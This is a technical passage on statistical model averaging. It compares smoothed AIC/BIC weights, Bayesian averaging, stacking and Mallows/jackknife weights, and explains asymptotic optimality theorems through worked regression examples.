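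Yao and colleagues ran this test on a simpler problem. Their data came from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, and the eight candidates were normal distributions with the same variance and means of 1 to 8. In a sample of fifteen with a mean of exactly 3.4, the posterior probability is 0.82 for the candidate with mean 3 and 0.18 for the one with mean 4. If four more copies of the candidate with mean 4 are added, the five together have a probability of 0.53. In their simulations, Bayesian averaging predicted worse as they added more copies, while weights from cross-validation changed only through numerical error.

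In practice, lists of candidate models contain near copies more often than exact ones. Burnham and Anderson warn against near copies, using data on 471 flour beetles exposed to carbon disulfide. They fitted twelve models of mortality, each with one of three curve shapes, either the dose or its logarithm, and with or without a squared term. Over the range of doses tested, the dose and its logarithm had a squared correlation of 0.996, so almost every plausible model had a near copy on the list.

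The best model's AIC weight was 0.19 in the full list. Dropping the logarithmic versions raises it to 0.37, which is about what the model and its twin had together. Removing twins made little difference to the balance between curve shapes because nearly all the leading models had one. A list is more dangerous when only some of its models have near copies, as when a forecaster tries six measures of unemployment and one of oil prices. (The beetle weight rose further, to 0.80, when Burnham and Anderson also removed the squared terms, which would have made predicted mortality fall with dose somewhere.)

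### Two half-right models

Suppose that $y=x_1+x_2+e$, where the regressors are independent with mean zero and variance one, and that one model uses only $x_1$ and the other only $x_2$. With plenty of data, each model estimates its own coefficient accurately, but omitting the other regressor gives it a squared bias of 1 per observation. A weight of $w$ on the first model and $1-w$ on the second gives a squared bias of $w^2+(1-w)^2$, so equal weights halve the squared bias to 0.5.

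Although the models are equally good, the smoothed weights move away from one half, toward zero and one, as $n$ grows. Both models have the same number of parameters, so the penalties cancel and AIC and BIC give identical weights. The difference between the scores then depends only on the residuals. It is a sum of $n$ random terms with mean zero, and its typical size grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$. With normal regressors, normal errors of variance one, and a variance estimated separately in each model, its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{3n}$.

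For 100 observations that is 17 points, and a difference of this size gives odds of about 5,800 to 1. One model or the other gets more than 95% of the weight in roughly 73% of samples, rising to 97% at 10,000 observations. Each model is equally likely to get the larger weight, and the squared bias goes back towards 1.

The same random difference has little effect on Mallows weights. With 100 observations, a difference of one standard deviation moves them only from 0.50 each to about 0.41 and 0.59, giving a squared bias of 0.52. As the sample grows, the Mallows weights approach one half, because the criterion depends on the combination's residuals, which are smallest when the models offset each other's errors.

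Requiring the weights to sum to one adds 0.5 per observation to the loss of even the best average. Weights of 1 and 1 would add the two fits and remove the bias completely. A single regression on both predictors would also remove it. The example shows a fault in the smoothed weights, but also that averaging cannot make up for a missing candidate model.

Yao and colleagues simulated a larger version with fifteen relevant predictors, fifteen single-predictor models, and samples of 5 to 200 observations. They judged each method by the log density that its combined forecast assigned to new outcomes. Weights from cross-validation appeared to do best, even in small samples. Bayesian averaging beat selecting a single model, but its advantage disappeared as its weight concentrated on one model.

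### Where the weight ends up

Exact ties are rare, so a fixed list of models usually has one member closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The log-likelihood gap between that model and any other then grows in proportion to $n$. The penalties grow no faster than $\ln n$, so all the smoothed weight goes to the closest model under both AIC and BIC. For normal regressions with a known common variance, the divergence per observation is the squared bias per observation divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the closest model is the least biased.

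Burnham and Anderson call the target of BIC the quasi-true model, which is the model on the list closest to the truth or, if several are tied, the one of these with the fewest parameters. They stress that a posterior probability near one does not make this model true. Their rule for ties works for nested models, where useless regressors change the log-likelihood by an amount that does not grow with $n$. It fails for the two half-right models, because adding a useless regressor to one of them would raise its BIC by only 4.6 points at $n=100$, far less than the random difference of 17.

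Concentrating the weight on one model does not always harm the forecast. If the coefficients stay fixed and the models are nested, the oracle weights also shift towards the largest model as its advantage in bias grows. With ten times the data, the difference in squared bias in the running example would be 80 and the oracle weight on the smaller model only 0.05. Giving that model no weight would add only 0.19 to the risk. The increase in risk is much greater when the models omit different things, because the best combination then uses several of them even in very large samples.

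Smoothed AIC can also perform poorly on a long nested list of models if the signals fall slowly. In the earlier example with a signal of $N/j^2$ in regressor $j$, the oracle average spreads its weight over a range of model sizes proportional to $\sqrt N$. A rough calculation suggests that smoothed AIC uses a much narrower range around the best single model. In very large samples it would therefore miss most of the 21% reduction in risk, though it would still smooth the choice between models of similar size.

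### What the simple formula has in its favour

The weights need only a likelihood and a parameter count from each model, which most software reports. They work for logistic regressions, count models and any other model with a likelihood, whereas the Mallows criterion requires linear estimators. Computing them doesn't require optimising over $M$ weights or estimating how each pair of models' errors moves together. This can matter when data are scarce, and smoothed BIC beat Mallows averaging in some of Hansen's small samples. Yao and colleagues found the leave-one-out scores unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter, and cross-validated weights unstable in very small samples.

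Related weights also come with a guarantee that holds at any sample size. Let $\hat r_m=RSS_m+2\sigma^2k_m-n\sigma^2$, the unbiased estimate of model $m$'s risk, and make the weights proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\hat r_m/\sigma^2)$. Smoothed AIC is the case $\lambda=1/2$. With normal errors and known variance, an unbiased estimate of the risk of the average is

$$\sum_m w_m\hat r_m+(4\lambda-1)\sum_m w_m\|\hat\mu_m-\hat\mu(w)\|^2 .$$

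The second sum measures how much the models disagree. Averaging subtracts it once, because part of the models' error cancels. But the weights respond to the same noise as the fits, and this adds it back $4\lambda$ times. At $\lambda=1/4$ the two effects balance. The first sum is never more than $(\sigma^2/\lambda)\ln M$ above the lowest $\hat r_m$, so the risk satisfies

$$R\le\min_m R_m+4\sigma^2\ln M .$$

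Leung and Barron proved bounds of this kind in 2006. In *Mixing least-squares estimators when the variance is unknown* (2008), Giraud adapted the method to an unknown variance and also obtained finite-sample bounds.

The guarantee applies to weights with half the exponent of smoothed AIC. In the running example, halving the exponent lowers the risk from 10.5 to about 10.0, well below the bound of 12.8. For the thirteen nested inflation regressions, the extra term in the bound is $10.3\sigma^2$. For all 4,096 subsets it is $33\sigma^2$, which is larger than the estimation variance of $13\sigma^2$ from using every predictor, so the bound is of little use for that list.

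The bound also compares the average with the best single model rather than the best combination. In the half-right example, a rule that put all its weight on either model would satisfy the bound but have twice the squared bias of an equal average.

### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can accept most of these examples but deny that they count against Bayesian reasoning. If the true model is on the list and the priors are right, averaging with posterior model probabilities as weights predicts best over repeated draws of models and coefficients from those priors. Statisticians call the case where the true model is on the list M-closed. In the M-complete case, the analyst has a true or fully believed model in mind but uses a list of simpler ones. In the M-open case, no candidate is true and the analyst cannot write down the true model. On the Bayesian's view, the mistake in the half-right example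 was to treat an M-open problem as M-closed.

Within the M-closed approach, the analyst can correct for duplicate models through the prior. If six near copies of one model each get the same prior probability as every other model, the prior strongly favours that model, so the analyst can divide one share among the six. George's "dilution" priors from 2010, which Yao and colleagues cite, do this for linear models. Such priors require the analyst to judge which models are too similar, and they do not stop the weight from concentrating when every model is wrong.

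Clyde and Iversen argued in 2013 that, in M-open problems, the analyst should treat the choice of weights as a decision and maximise the expected accuracy of the combined forecast. Since the distribution of future data is unknown, cross-validation is used to estimate that accuracy. With squared error, this gives the same leave-one-out criterion as jackknife weights, except that the predictions come from Bayesian fits. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) gives the approach a formal Bayesian justification in the M-complete case. The argument does not fully carry over to M-open problems, because they have no specified distribution under which the cross-validated error could converge to the expected error.

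Yao and colleagues extended stacking from point forecasts to whole predictive distributions. Their weights maximise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_m),$$

where $p(y_i\mid y_{-i},M_m)$ is the density that model $m$ gives to outcome $i$ after being fitted without it. The logarithm applies to the mixture, so a model earns weight by giving high density to outcomes that the others predict badly. Smoothed AIC adds up each model's log densities separately, which loses that information.

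Matching the whole distribution, and not only its mean, can matter. In the example with a true mean of 3.4, infinitely many weightings of the eight candidates have that mean, including some that spread weight over distributions far from the data. All of these have the same squared error, but the log score is better when the weight is on candidates near the data. No mixture matches the true distribution, because combining normals with different means gives a variance above 1.

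Yao and colleagues also tried to improve the exponential weights by replacing AIC with a leave-one-out log score and averaging the resulting weights over many random reweightings of the observations. The averaging keeps the weights away from 0 and 1 when the scores are uncertain. When no model was true, this method predicted better than the unmodified weights but not as well as stacking. They recommend it mainly as an approximation that takes less computation.

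Stacking also did well in an M-closed experiment in which the largest of fifteen nested regressions was the true model. In large samples, almost every method put its weight on that regression. The exceptions were Bayesian averaging and selection by marginal likelihood, and Yao and colleagues attribute their failure to the priors on the coefficients. The case for posterior probabilities therefore depends on good priors as well as on having the true model among the candidates.

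The same issue arises again in Large Language Bayes, which uses a language model to generate candidate statistical models and weights them by their likelihoods. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect a true model among the candidates, and replaces the likelihood-based weights with stacking. Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid weights by building a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. In the half-right example, this larger model is the regression on both predictors. When the candidates are complicated, the larger model may be too hard to specify or compute.

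## Asymptotic optimality when no candidate model is true

Mallows and jackknife weights minimise an estimate of the combination's risk, and that estimate may be low at the chosen weights partly by chance. Asymptotic optimality theorems give conditions under which this effect of chance becomes negligible as the sample grows. The main condition is that the total risk of even the best combination keeps growing, which normally means that no candidate model is true.

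### What the property promises

Let $\mathcal W$ be the set of permitted weight vectors and $\hat w$ the vector that the forecaster estimates. Hansen and Racine define asymptotic optimality for loss and for risk:

$$\frac{L(\hat w)}{\min_{w\in\mathcal W}L(w)}\to_p1,\qquad \frac{R(\hat w)}{\min_{w\in\mathcal W}R(w)}\to_p1 .$$

The symbol $\to_p1$ means that the probability of a ratio exceeding 1.01, or any other number greater than one, goes to zero as $n$ grows. The loss version compares the estimated weights with the best weights for the particular sample, while the risk version compares them with the oracle weights.

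$R(\hat w)$ is the risk function evaluated at $\hat w$, as if the forecaster had fixed those weights in advance. Peng and colleagues also consider the expected loss $E\,L(\hat w)$, which accounts for the same noise affecting both the weights and the fits. The two are often close. In the running example with known variance and normal errors, $R(\hat w)$ averages 9.5 for Mallows weights and the expected loss is 9.6, compared with 8.7 for the oracle.

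Once the sample is large enough, the estimated weights do about as well as the oracle weights for the same candidates. Equal weights are normally among the permitted vectors, so the estimated weights then also cannot do noticeably worse than a simple average of those models. But Hansen and Racine stress that the optimality depends on the list of candidate models. If energy prices drive inflation and all thirteen regressions omit them, the asymptotically optimal combination may still forecast badly.

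Shao's *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (1997) makes a similar distinction for selecting a single model. A procedure is loss efficient if its loss divided by the lowest loss among the candidate models tends to one. This does not imply that the fitted values approach the true conditional means, because sometimes no candidate model's fitted values do.

### Why minimising the criterion nearly minimises the loss

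Adding the Mallows penalty to the earlier expansion of the squared residuals gives the loss plus a constant and two random terms:

$$C(w)=L(w)+e'e+A(w)+B(w),$$

$$A(w)=2e'(I-P(w))\mu,\qquad B(w)=2\big[\sigma^2k(w)-e'P(w)e\big].$$

As before, both random terms have mean zero for fixed weights and errors of equal variance.

Suppose that $A(w)+B(w)$ is never more than 5% of the loss in either direction, whatever the permitted weights. Let $w^\circ$ be the weights with the lowest loss. Because $\hat w$ minimises $C$,

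$$0.95\,L(\hat w)\le C(\hat w)-e'e\le C(w^\circ)-e'e\le1.05\,L(w^\circ),$$

so the loss with estimated weights is at most 1.105 times the lowest loss. If the 5% shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, the ratio tends to one.

Hansen's lecture notes on model selection apply this argument to the choice of a single model. They also show that $L/R$ tends to one uniformly over all candidates, so it is enough to compare the random terms with the risk, which is not random.

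With normal errors of variance one, the variance of $A(w)+B(w)$ is four times the squared bias plus eight times the estimation variance. Its standard deviation is therefore at most $2.8\sqrt{R(w)}$, which is small relative to $R(w)$ when $R(w)$ is large. At the oracle weights in the running example, the standard deviation is 7.1 and the risk is 8.7, so the criterion is a poor guide to the loss. If we multiply every squared bias and every number of coefficients by 100, the standard deviation rises to 71 and the risk to 867, so the random terms are typically about 8% of the risk.

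The estimated weights do much better than one would expect from these percentages, because much of the noise in the criterion is common to neighbouring weights and so hardly affects the choice between them. The expected loss of the Mallows average exceeds the oracle's risk by about 1, both in the original example and after everything is made 100 times larger. The ratio of the two falls from 1.11 to 1.001 because this excess, which comes from estimating the weight, is divided by a much larger risk.

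With unequal variances, $B(w)$ generally has a nonzero mean that can grow as fast as the risk. In the earlier example, the Mallows combination had 1.19 times the oracle's risk, and multiplying everything by 100 would leave that ratio unchanged. Andrews showed in 1991 that Mallows selection is not optimal when variances differ, and Hansen accepted that Mallows averaging fails in the same way.

Replacing $\sigma^2$ with an estimate adds $2(\hat\sigma^2-\sigma^2)k(w)$ to the criterion. Hansen's theorem still holds if the estimate converges to $\sigma^2$. But as Shao points out, the usual estimate from the largest model is guaranteed to converge only if the list contains a correct model. Hansen avoids this problem by requiring the model used for the estimate to grow with the sample.

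### Controlling every weight vector at once

For any one weight vector, the random terms are probably small when the risk is large. But the minimisation searches over all permitted vectors and could select one where the terms happen to be large. Li (1987), in *Asymptotic Optimality for C_p, C_L, Cross-Validation and Generalized Cross-Validation*, solved this problem for a discrete set of candidates.

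The proof uses two inequalities that Whittle published in 1960. If the errors are independent and have bounded moments of order $4s$, there is a constant $K$ such that

$$E|A(w)|^{2s}\le K\,R(w)^s,\qquad E|B(w)|^{2s}\le K\,R(w)^s .$$

The moments have to be of order $4s$, twice the power on the left, because $B(w)$ contains products of two errors. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that either term exceeds a fraction $\delta$ of the risk by $K/(\delta^{2s}R(w)^s)$. Adding these bounds over all the permitted vectors gives a bound on the probability that any of them causes trouble. It is therefore sufficient that

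$$\sum_{w\in\mathcal W}R(w)^{-s}\to0 .$$

With $J$ permitted vectors and a lowest risk of $\xi$, the sum is at most $J/\xi^s$. If $J$ is 1,000 and $\xi$ is 100, this is 10 for $s=1$, 0.1 for $s=2$ and 0.001 for $s=3$. Ruling out very large errors more strictly thus allows more candidates for the same risk. (These figures are not probabilities, because they leave out $K$ and $\delta$.)

Selection from a nested list needs no limit on the number of models. A model with $k$ coefficients has a risk of at least $\sigma^2k$, so with $s=2$ it contributes at most $1/(\sigma^4k^2)$ to the sum. The total contribution of all models with more than $K$ coefficients is therefore negligible when $K$ is large, even if there are infinitely many of them. The contribution of the finitely many smaller models tends to zero if the lowest risk tends to infinity.

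### Why it helps that every model is wrong

All the theorems here require the growing-risk condition $\xi_n\to\infty$, where $\xi_n$ is the lowest total risk with $n$ observations. If a model with six coefficients is true and $\sigma^2=1$, $\xi_n$ never exceeds 6, however large the sample, so the random terms never become small relative to it. Hansen notes that Mallows averaging does not satisfy the optimality property in that case.

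When infinitely many regressors matter, the total risk is not bounded in this way. The total squared bias of a fixed model keeps growing with the sample size, and adding regressors increases the estimation variance, so $\xi_n$ goes to infinity even with averaging.

With Hansen's declining coefficients, the risk $\xi_n$ grows like $n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$, where a higher $\alpha$ means a faster decline. Doubling $\xi_n$ takes four times as much data at $\alpha=0.5$ and sixteen times as much at $\alpha=1.5$. The easier the truth is to approximate with a few regressors, the more data it takes for $\xi_n$ to become large, as the growing-risk condition requires.

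Strictly, the condition concerns the size of the risk, not whether a model is true. Xu and Zhang (2024) observe in *On Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging When True Model Is Included* that $\xi_n$ can also go to infinity when the list contains a true model, provided that the true model gains coefficients as the sample grows. The condition does exclude a true model of fixed size.

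### Approximation that improves and approximation that does not

Total risk adds up errors over all $n$ observations, so it can grow without individual forecasts getting worse. The accuracy of a typical forecast depends on $\xi_n/n$, which may or may not go to zero.

Take the earlier example in which regressor $j$ carries a signal of $N/j^2$, with $N=n$, orthogonal regressors and $\sigma^2=1$. One forecaster keeps adding nested models as the sample grows. Another always uses the same thirteen, with 1 to 13 regressors, like the inflation list. The lowest attainable risks are approximately:

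| Observations | Growing list, total risk | Growing list, risk per observation | Thirteen models, total risk | Thirteen models, risk per observation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 157 | 0.016 | 753 | 0.075 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,570 | 0.0016 | 74,053 | 0.074 |

The two cases have the same truth and differ only in whether the forecaster extends the list of models. With the growing list, every model is wrong, but the approximation improves and the total risk grows more slowly than $n$. With thirteen models, the regressors beyond the thirteenth account for a squared bias of 0.074 per observation, which no weights can remove, so the total risk eventually grows in proportion to $n$.

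The optimality ratio is easiest to bring to one when every model stays misspecified as the sample grows, because the unavoidable error is then much larger than any error from the weights. At 10,000 observations, the largest of the thirteen regressions has a risk of 753.4, against 753.3 for the oracle average. Minimising training error always picks this largest model, so it achieves a ratio of 1.0001 with no penalty for model size. At 100 observations, however, the same rule has a risk of 20.4, about 26% above the oracle's.

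Shao showed that selection also remains loss efficient when the penalty per coefficient goes to infinity, as BIC's does, if the squared bias per observation of every wrong model stays above a positive constant and the total penalty is small relative to $n$. The theorem does not require the variance estimate to converge to $\sigma^2$.

The choice of penalty matters much more when the approximation improves. In the growing list at 10,000 observations, a penalty of two per coefficient leads to a model with about 100 regressors, the best size. BIC's penalty of $\ln n$, or 9.2, reduces this to about 35 regressors and raises the risk by roughly 60%.

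The ratio can also be close to one when the entire gain from averaging has been lost. In the running example with another omitted predictor, the inflated variance estimate cancelled that gain and left a risk of 50. This is only 1.03 times the oracle's risk of 48.7, because both include a squared bias of 40 from the omitted predictor.

Asymptotic optimality is more informative under permanent misspecification when the models omit different things. With the two half-right models, the ratio tends to one for Mallows weights but is near 2 in most large samples for smoothed AIC, because smoothed AIC gives one model almost all the weight.

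Recent work still relies on misspecification. *Spatially Varying Coefficient Mallows Model Averaging* (2026), whose regressions let coefficients differ between places, proves loss optimality when all the candidates are wrong. It presents this as a theoretical advantage over selection by AIC or BIC and over smoothed weights. But a theorem about Mallows weights establishes an advantage only if the alternatives don't reach the same limit. Smoothed AIC doesn't reach it with the half-right models, but even the unpenalised choice does with the thirteen nested ones.

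*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) covers forecasts for cases whose predictors are distributed differently from those in the training data. It averages candidates that correct for this difference to different degrees. Let $\xi$ be the lowest attainable excess error per new case. The theorem requires $M^2/(n\xi^2)\to0$, so even with a fixed number of candidates, $\xi$ can shrink only more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. This allows permanent misspecification but excludes candidates whose approximation error falls at that rate or faster. The penalty may go to infinity if it grows more slowly than $n\xi$, much as in Shao's result.

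### From selecting one model to averaging many

Li's theorem covers any estimator that is linear in the outcomes, including an average with fixed weights, $P(w)y$. Hansen could therefore treat each permitted weight vector as a separate model. Later proofs allowed more realistic model lists and weights. *A New Study on Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging* (Zhang, 2020) gave a condition that is especially easy to interpret.

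The table compares the main assumptions. $R_m$ is the risk of model $m$ alone, $N$ is a fixed whole number, and $q$ is the largest number of candidate models with the same number of coefficients.

| Theorem | Permitted weights | Candidate models | Order of error moments | Condition on risk |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Li, selection | All on one model | Linear estimators | $4s$ | $\sum_m R_m^{-s}\to0$ |
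| Hansen, Mallows | Multiples of $1/N$ | Nested, any number | $4(N+1)$ | $\xi_n\to\infty$ |
| Wan and colleagues, Mallows | Continuous | Nested or not | 4 | $M\sum_m R_m/\xi_n^2\to0$ |
| Hansen and Racine, jackknife | Multiples of $1/N$ | Nested or not | $4(N+1)$ | $\xi_n\to\infty$ and $q^N/\xi_n\to0$ |
| Zhang, Mallows | Continuous | Nested or not | 4 | $M^2/\xi_n\to0$ |

Hansen's grid makes the number of weight vectors countable and gives any model in use a weight of at least $1/N$. If that model has $k$ coefficients, the combination's risk is at least $\sigma^2k/N^2$, so large models contribute negligibly to Li's sum, as they do in nested selection. This bound would fail with continuous weights, because a huge model could receive a weight of 0.0001 and add almost nothing to the risk.

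A finer grid requires stronger assumptions about the errors. With steps of one half, the thirteen inflation regressions have 91 permitted weight vectors, and the theorem requires finite error moments of order 12. With steps of a tenth, there are 646,646 vectors and the required order is 44. Normal errors have finite moments of every order, but errors with a $t$ distribution on five degrees of freedom lack the finite eighth moments required even for $N=1$, where averaging reduces to selecting a single model.

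In practice, forecasters ignore the grid. Hansen and Racine call it a technical artefact of the proof and compute their weights over the continuous set. This is reasonable for computation, but the theorem does not cover the weights that people use. The grid may also exclude useful combinations.

Wan and colleagues closed this gap and dropped the requirement of nesting, objecting that there is often no clear basis for ordering the regressors. Hansen's lecture notes on model averaging explain the main step for $A(w)$. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, $A(w)$ is a weighted average of the single-model terms, so

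$$\max_w\frac{|A(w)|}{R(w)}\le\frac{\max_m|A_m|}{\xi_n},$$

where $A_m$ is the value of $A(w)$ when model $m$ gets all the weight. The proof now needs to control only $M$ terms instead of infinitely many weight vectors.

But one poor candidate can break the condition, because the denominator is the lowest risk of any combination even when the largest $A_m$ comes from a terrible model. A regression on a constant alone typically has a total risk proportional to $n$, and with this model on the list, $\xi_n$ must grow faster than $\sqrt n$. In the growing-list example, $\xi_n$ is about $1.57\sqrt n$, so the condition fails, although a forecaster could give the constant-only model no weight.

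Hansen and Racine again restricted the weights to a grid, but extended the theory to errors of unequal variance. Li's argument, as Andrews extended it, shows that jackknife weights are optimal for the risk of the leave-one-out predictions. Hansen and Racine then prove that the ratio of this risk to the ordinary risk tends to one for all permitted weights, which requires every leverage to go to zero. Earlier theorems on selection by cross-validation also assumed that the lowest risk per observation goes to zero. Hansen and Racine dropped this assumption, so their theorem also covers permanent misspecification.

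Their theorem allows models that are not nested, but only if few of them have the same size. Among the 4,096 inflation regressions, 924 use exactly six of the twelve predictors, so $q$ is 924. With weights in steps of one half, $\xi_n$ would have to be large relative to $924^2$, or about 850,000. If the list of models is fixed and the risk grows without limit, the condition is eventually met, but that gives little assurance with 200 quarters of data.

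Zhang's theorem allows continuous weights and non-nested models, and makes no assumption about the risk of the worst model. A useless candidate affects the condition only by adding one to $M$. Peng compares Zhang's condition with that of Wan and colleagues, both for errors with bounded fourth moments. Zhang's condition, $M^2/\xi_n \to 0$, is weaker than Wan's, $M\sum_m R_m/\xi_n^2 \to 0$, because each candidate model has a risk of at least $\xi_n$, which makes $M\sum_m R_m/\xi_n^2$ at least $M^2/\xi_n$.

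Hansen's result allows any number of nested models, but Zhang's does not. If the lowest total risk is 157, as in the growing list at 10,000 observations, $M$ must be well below 12 for $M^2/\xi_n$ to be small. With the thirteen fixed models, $M^2$ is 169. At 10,000 observations the ratio is 0.22, because permanent misspecification has raised the lowest risk to 753. At 200 observations the lowest risk is about 25 and the ratio is nearly 7.

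## How the set of candidate models limits the guarantee

An asymptotically optimal combination is nearly as good as the best combination of the same models. This guarantee is weak if the theorem covers only lists that leave out the good models. Peng and colleagues showed that, with the usual nested models, the conditions of Wan and colleagues and of Zhang hold only for such lists.

### Conditions that exclude the best models

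In the growing-list example, regressor $j$ has a coefficient of $1/j$ and therefore a signal of $n/j^2$. The best single model has about $\sqrt n$ regressors and a risk per observation of about $2/\sqrt n$.

Suppose the list stops at $M$ regressors, with $M$ well below $\sqrt n$. Every average of these models omits the later regressors, so the lowest total risk $\xi_n$ is about $n/M$. Zhang's condition, $M^2/\xi_n\to0$, becomes $M^3/n\to0$, and the 2010 condition of Wan and colleagues is at least as strict. $M$ must therefore grow more slowly than $n^{1/3}$, so the risk per observation falls more slowly than $n^{-1/3}$. The best single nested model has a risk per observation that falls at the rate $n^{-1/2}$. A list long enough to include that model would break the condition, because $\xi_n$ levels off at about $1.57\sqrt n$ while $M^2$ is at least $n$.

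With 10,000 observations, $n^{1/3}$ is about 21. The best average of the first 21 models has a risk of 0.049 per observation, compared with 0.020 for a single regression on 100 regressors. With a million observations, the best average of the first 100 models has five times the risk of the best single model. A forecaster who kept to the condition could have asymptotically optimal weights and still do much worse than someone who selected a single model from a longer list.

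This is an objection to the theorems rather than to Mallows averaging. A forecaster can still minimise the criterion over 1,000 models, but these theorems then guarantee nothing about the result.

Hansen's theorem allows long nested lists but restricts the weights to multiples of $1/N$. Peng and colleagues proved that when the coefficients decline slowly, any fixed grid raises the lowest attainable risk by a constant factor between 1 and 2, however large the sample. In the $1/j$ example, the increase is 27% for selection (the grid with $N=1$), about 10% for weights in steps of one half and 3% for steps of one fifth, so a moderately fine grid loses little.

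Peng and colleagues used simulations to compare these restrictions with ordinary Mallows averaging over all nested models. The table gives the average loss relative to that benchmark with 1,000 observations and a known error variance. The short lists contain roughly $\sqrt{m^*}$ or $m^*/2$ models, where $m^*$ is the size of the best single model.

| Restriction | Coefficients $1/j$ | Coefficients $\exp(-j^{0.75})$ | Coefficients $\exp(-j^{1.25})$ |
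|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights in steps of one half | 1.09 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Weights in steps of one fifth | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| About $m^*/2$ models | 1.43 | 4.08 | 8.51 |
| About $\sqrt{m^*}$ models | 3.74 | 10.47 | 8.51 |

Truncating the list of candidate models is far more harmful than rounding the weights. When the coefficients decline very fast, weights restricted to a coarse grid even do better than continuous weights, because fine adjustments gain little and estimating them adds noise.

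### How much averaging can gain over selection

AIC selection can perform asymptotically as well as the best single model on the list. Peng and Yang (2022), in *On improvability of model selection by model averaging*, pointed out that this does not justify selection if an average of the same models would be much better. The earlier result that averaging has a lasting advantage when the coefficients decline slowly, but not when they decline exponentially, comes from their comparison for nested models. *From Model Selection to Model Averaging* (2022) extended the comparison to a wider class of nested regressions.

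For coefficients proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ above one half, the size of the gain follows from the block formula. Writing $x=1/(2\alpha)$, the risk of the best average divided by that of the best single model tends to

$$\frac{\pi x(1-x)}{\sin(\pi x)} .$$

The saving is largest at $\alpha=1$, where it is 21%, and falls to 17% at $\alpha=2$ and 13% at $\alpha=3$. These figures are for oracle weights, so estimated weights could not save more on average in large samples.

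*Non-nested least-squares model averaging* (Cui and Yang, 2026) proves that the risk of an average of nested models is always at least half that of the best single model, whatever the coefficients or the number of models. Two models are enough to come arbitrarily close to this limit. Suppose the smaller model has a squared bias of 100 and almost no variance, and the larger has a variance of 100 and no bias. Each has a risk of about 100, and their equal average has a risk of about 50.

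Models that are not nested have no such limit, because their biases can cancel. In one of Cui and Yang's examples, each of $L$ candidates uses a different group of about $r$ regressors to approximate the same signal. Leaving aside regressors that all the models share, the total risk is of order $r$ for the best single model and $1+r/L$ for the best average. If the shared regressors add little variance, the ratio of the average's risk to the single model's can go to zero. A forecaster who wants large gains from averaging should therefore look for models whose errors differ, like the half-right models.

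### Longer lists and grouped regressors

Peng and colleagues fixed the theory for nested models by allowing continuous weights and a list of candidates long enough to contain the best model. They measure performance against the lowest risk that any average of all the nested models could achieve, even when the forecaster uses a shorter list.

Their proof bounds the risk added by estimating the weights and compares it with this lowest total risk. If the forecaster uses every nested model and the coefficients decline as a power of $j$, the added risk is at most of order $(\ln n)^3$. The lowest total risk grows as a power of $n$, so the ratio of the total risk with estimated weights to the lowest total risk tends to one. The theorem assumes errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's and a sufficiently accurate variance estimate.

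If the coefficients decline exponentially, the lowest total risk also grows only as a power of $\ln n$, and the bound on the added risk can exceed it. The proof then fails, although the method may still work. Grouping the regressors helps because it reduces the number of weights. The groups must grow slowly, so that regressors in the same group have similar signals and need similar shrinkage.

In Peng's version of this construction, the smallest model has about $\ln p$ regressors, where $p$ is the number available, and each later model adds a group of regressors about $1+1/\ln p$ times as large as the previous group. With 10,000 regressors, the candidate models have 10, 21, 33, 46 and so on up to 10,000 regressors, so there are 46 models instead of 10,000. In the $1/j$ example with 10,000 observations, restricting the candidates this way raises the lowest attainable risk by only about 0.2%.

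The table shows where Peng and colleagues could prove that Mallows averaging attains the benchmark.

| Candidate models | Weights | Coefficients $j^{-\alpha}$, $\alpha>1/2$ | Coefficients $\exp(-j^a)$, $a>0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nested models | Fixed grid | No | Yes |
| A short list that meets the 2010 condition | Continuous | No | No |
| All nested models | Continuous | Yes | Not established |
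| Slowly growing groups | Continuous | Yes | If $a<1/2$ |
| Sizes within a fixed factor of the selected model's | Continuous | No | Yes |

The grid and the narrow range around a selected model succeed when the decline is fast because selection alone is already nearly optimal then. No method in the table is proved to work in both columns for every rate of decline. Grouping the regressors gives the widest guarantee to a forecaster who doesn't know the rate.

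The guarantee needs very large samples if we take the bound literally. In the $1/j$ example with 10,000 observations, the lowest total risk is 157 and $(\ln n)^3$ is 781. The risk exceeds $(\ln n)^3$ only above about six million observations, and the bound also contains an unknown constant.

Simulations suggest that the method does better than the bound guarantees. In *Mallows-type model averaging*, Peng tested the grouped list with 100 to 12,800 observations and 1,000 simulated samples per setting. The errors had heavy tails, following either a $t$ distribution with five degrees of freedom or a Pareto distribution with shape parameter 5. When the coefficients declined as a power of $j$, the ratio of the average loss to the lowest attainable risk fell gradually towards one. The ratio also fell clearly when the coefficients followed $\exp(-j^{0.05})$, which declines very slowly at first. When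 they followed $\exp(-j^{0.5})$, it stayed well above one even in the largest samples.

These results agree with the theory, which Peng extended to errors with only a bounded fourth moment. The extended theorem covers exponential decline only for $a<1/4$, so it applies to $a=0.05$ but not to $a=0.5$.

### Guarantees at a given sample size

Asymptotic optimality results fix the data-generating process and let the sample grow. Kabaila (2002), in *On Variable Selection in Linear Regression*, warned that comparing selection criteria this way can mislead. Shibata (1981) had compared AIC with BIC for one fixed process at a time, and readers took the results to mean that AIC is better in large samples. Kabaila instead compared the criteria at each sample size over every process in a simple class that satisfied Shibata's assumptions, and found that AIC was not better than BIC however large the sample.

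The same problem affects averaging. In the $1/j$ example, the lowest total risk is about 15 with 100 observations and 1,570 with a million. If every coefficient is a hundred times smaller, a million observations give the same signals as 100 did before, and the lowest total risk is again 15. Estimating the weights then adds as much risk, relative to that minimum, as it did with 100 observations. At any sample size, the optimality ratio is still far from one for some possible values of the coefficients, and the forecaster doesn't know whether the actual values are among them.

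Peng's finite-sample bounds address this by holding for all truths at once. They apply to Mallows weights with any $M$ least-squares candidates, nested or not, and errors with bounded fourth moments. If the average squared conditional mean is bounded and the variance estimate is accurate enough, then

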